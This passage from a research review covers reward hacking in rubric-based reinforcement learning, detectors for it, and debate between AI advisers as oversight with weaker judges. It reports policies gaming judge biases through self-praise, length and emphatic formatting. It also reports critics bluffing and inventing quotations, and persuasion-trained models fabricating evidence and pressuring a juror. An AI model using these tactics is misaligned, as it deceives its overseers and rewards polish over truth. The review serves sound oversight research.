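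On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with expert labels, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. But other variants of the training algorithm achieved most of that gain, and the best trailed MetaRubric by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each setting had only one training run.

Revising the rubric seems to matter more than the evidence checks. When Fan and Yoon kept the checks but froze the rubric's wording and weights, the score on HealthBench-Hard fell from 13.02 to 9.85, below ordinary GRPO's 10.56. The same happened on a test with dental X-rays. Training a new policy with only the final version of the rubric scored only 9.04. A developer probably can't get the same benefit by reusing the finished rubric, because its emphasis suits the mistakes of a policy late in training.

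### Detecting hacking during training

A developer could also watch for hacking and stop the run or repair the reward. To test detectors, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. The study behind the additive model of a judge's score, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, creates such runs by adding a known bias to a judge. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *OPD Before RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

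biased score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout. The ordinary judge has biases too, but its score shows whether the policy is improving apart from the added bias.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to pick up a feature sooner if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to pick it up. By the same reasoning, a policy should quickly learn to write longer answers under a rubric that mainly rewards including specific content, because longer answers meet more of the criteria from the start.

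The damage was clearest on the task itself. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model judge, some of the policies that had learned to exploit a bias lost almost no points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward the same features.

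They then built an agent that reads the training log, compares early and late answers, and looks for a growing habit that could explain the rising scores. It had no access to the ordinary judge's separate score and wasn't told which bias they had added. The best version found all six cases and was off from the estimated starting point by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real judges also have several biases at once, which may be harder to separate.

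Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They give the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the policy no longer has the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests the policy has learned to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal closely followed the reference judges' rubric scores (correlation 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's score kept rising until almost the end of every run, so it was not a useful warning under the weak judge.

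This signal can help a developer stop training before judge errors dominate, but it won't reveal what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until close to the end of training, but that training produced the medical policy that the reference judges ranked below the original model when they graded without the rubric.

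## Debate experiments with judges weaker than the models they grade

A judge that can solve a problem can compare a polished response with its own answer. When the problem is too hard for the judge, fluency, confidence and apparent thoroughness may be the clearest cues left. The results on the restyled JudgeBench pairs fit this pattern. The weak training judges in the rubric experiments faced a similar difficulty, and so will any older or cheaper model that supplies the reward for a newer one.

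### One adviser or two

Strong models can advise a weak judge. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Suppose a model writes a fluent proof with a false step in line 12. A judge that can't follow the whole proof may accept it. An opponent can point to line 12, which leaves the judge with one step to check. But the opponent could also confidently invent an error in a correct proof, so the method works only if the judge checks the step.

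In 2024 experiments, the results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge had not read, and debate beat consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking reasoning. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which the judge again could not see the text, reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

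### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic then decides whether to agree with the solution. The judge reads the solution and the critic's response, then says whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic, and in the answer-only version, the judge reads only the solution.

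The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of programming tasks with tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles with known answers. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much higher or lower the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
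| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

The small changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The gain in the first row depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, and it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

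Debate helped when the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the answer-only judge. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the answer-only judge.

The judges in those two pairings also checked less when a critic was present. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's position instead of testing it. A judge that does this seems especially likely to respond to how confidently the critic writes, though Elasky and colleagues did not test that possibility.

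Where debate worked, it mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which would matter in training because each false approval rewards a mistake. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough for labelling answers. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the verdicts.

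### Letting the advisers reach agreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the advisers change their answers. Two models that disagreed looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their answers depended. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's, for up to five turns, and the judge read the discussion. In the debate version, both advisers had to defend their original answers throughout.

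The reason this might help a weak judge is simple. Ignoring the rare cases in which the judge rejects both advisers,

judge's accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right adviser. In debate the advisers always still disagree, so accuracy is just q, which falls towards ½ as the judge gets weaker. If the advisers usually settle on the truth between themselves, q hardly matters.

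Jiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B as judges, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right. "Independent advice" means that each adviser argued without reading the other's arguments.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Independent advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
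| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Debate scored 49.2% on average, about what a judge would get by choosing between the two advisers at random. It beat independent advice in only 4 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, while disagreement resolution beat it in 9. But always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have scored slightly higher overall than disagreement resolution, so much of that method's success came from getting the weaker adviser to concede.

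Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. In a comparison that used only GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something useful from the conflict.

The advisers agreed at least 96% of the time, leaving the judge little to do. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, right or wrong. The method therefore moves the risk of error from the judge to the advisers. In 36% of its recorded moves, GPT-4o switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and the results don't show whether Claude's reasoning or its manner persuaded it. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest. They did not use the method in training, where two models rewarded for a convincing agreement might learn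 to agree on something false.

### Better accuracy does not show that style has lost its influence

None of the experiments so far varied the style of the arguments while keeping their content the same. A judge can become more accurate under debate and still respond to style just as strongly. Suppose that, without debate, the content of the arguments adds 0.2 to the log-odds that a judge picks the right answer, while polish adds 0.8 if it is on the right side and subtracts 0.8 if it is on the wrong side. Debate might then raise the contribution of content to 1.0 without changing the effect of polish.

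| | Right side more polished | Wrong side more polished | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 73% | 35% | 54% |
| With debate | 86% | 55% | 70% |

Average accuracy rises by 16 points, but accuracy still changes by 31 points when the polish moves from one side to the other. Training a policy on these verdicts would therefore reward polish.

Experiments often hide this effect because the same model writes for both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19 before human judges. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before. The researchers screened out claims whose wording might give away the answer, but they did not vary the wording of the arguments.

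In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, each limited to 100 words per turn. Judges decided between statements about little-known technologies, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.07).

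When both sides use the same model and word limit, their writing is similarly polished, so style is less likely to decide the average debate. This setup doesn't show what would happen if one side had learned to write the way the judge prefers.

No published study appears to have paraphrased or standardised debate arguments before a judge read them. The experiment would be fairly easy to run on existing transcripts. Researchers could rewrite both sides in one plain style, check that the claims and stated confidence were unchanged, and have the same judge decide again. They could then polish only the side arguing for the wrong answer and count how many verdicts changed.

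A clearer argument can also be less persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral and other subjective questions before Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they had consistently favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that went against a model's usual position, especially for clarity and relevance. This suggests that Haiku wasn't simply choosing the clearest writing, but these questions have no answer key, so we can't check whether it chose well.

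### Content and form in legal arguments

Researchers tried to separate content from style in debates well before language models could take part. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) analysed 118 formal debates between people and predicted the winning side 73.7% of the time by combining features of the language with an estimate of each topic's strength. Those predictions can't show what changed an audience's mind.

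Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closer to an experiment. They had four models write arguments of up to 300 words for each party in 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Twenty judge configurations, which included small and large models with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases. Each advocate argued for both parties, so an advocate that won more than half the time had an advantage beyond the merits of its cases. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

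The advantage might come from better legal points or from better presentation. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the parties' arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gap between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judge configurations, but never by a statistically significant amount.

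An advocate with the summary also argued against the same model without it. Legal content had some effect, since the version with the summary won more often in all eight tests. Its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, though only one result was significant on its own.

The rest of the advantage may come partly from substance, because two advocates with the same list of points can still differ in how well they choose among them and apply them to the facts. Suttle and Lillis say they cannot measure how much content and form each contributed. Restyling a finished argument without changing its legal points would be a cleaner test.

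Their results also show why a judge that is hard to persuade may not be a good one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the choice of advocate, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the parties and their arguments appeared in the opposite order. Like the judge that gives every answer 5 out of 10, it seemed unaffected by rhetoric largely because it could not tell the arguments apart.

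### Debate verdicts as a training reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate verdicts to train a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. They measured the results with an answer key that played no part in the reward.

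In the ordinary version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solution's reward.

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Its solutions began to use authoritative language and included remarks made to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to correctness as before. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about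 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

Staying near the peak is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

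The judge's preference for style persisted under debate. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to add limits of 50 to 150 words, which prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it. The limits addressed only the length bias, which they had already noticed. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language, although the policy's accuracy remained stable.

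The problem got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold or capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the policy reply to the critique refocused the judge on the mathematics and nearly restored the stronger judge's accuracy, even though the replies also used capitals and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished answers.

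Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it grade one at a time, because its choices depended on more than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps, which should have made solutions easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

The critic also had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify the solutions accurately. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Persuasive falsehoods may be even harder to counter outside mathematics, because a judge has less to check there.

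### Training models to persuade

A debater learns to change a judge's mind, so it matters what a model learns when persuasion is its only goal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was mainly the increase in that probability.

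Training worked very well by this measure. With a sceptical juror who began at 10%, the smaller model's average increase went from 49 percentage points to 86, and the larger model's from 37 to 86. But fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also more often misrepresented the real evidence and pressured the juror to change its belief. These are changes in substance, so a grader that ignored style could still reward them if it didn't check the evidence.

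Honest methods such as logical argument were associated with larger changes in belief too. The reward simply did not distinguish them from fabrication.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and honest examples.** A list of acceptable and unacceptable methods, and practice on clean examples, reduced misconduct at first. Much of the benefit disappeared once the models trained on persuasion alone.
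- **Teaching the model to spot fabrications.** The models became nearly perfect at recognising invented evidence in a test, but used unacceptable methods almost as often as before.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting reward for each unacceptable method worked much better. Combined with instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, penalties cut the number of such methods per case by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one.

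The penalties also made the models less persuasive than training on belief change alone. They reduced pressure and coercion more than they reduced distortion of the facts, and distortion is the greater danger when a judge can't check the substance. The same model assigned the penalties and counted the misconduct afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from distortions it no longer detected.

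These trials had no defence lawyer. One with the same list of evidence could have pointed out when a claim was not on it, which is the kind of help debate is meant to provide. But Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge accepted invented quotations from a solution it could read, so the defence lawyer's corrections would help only if the juror checked them against the list.
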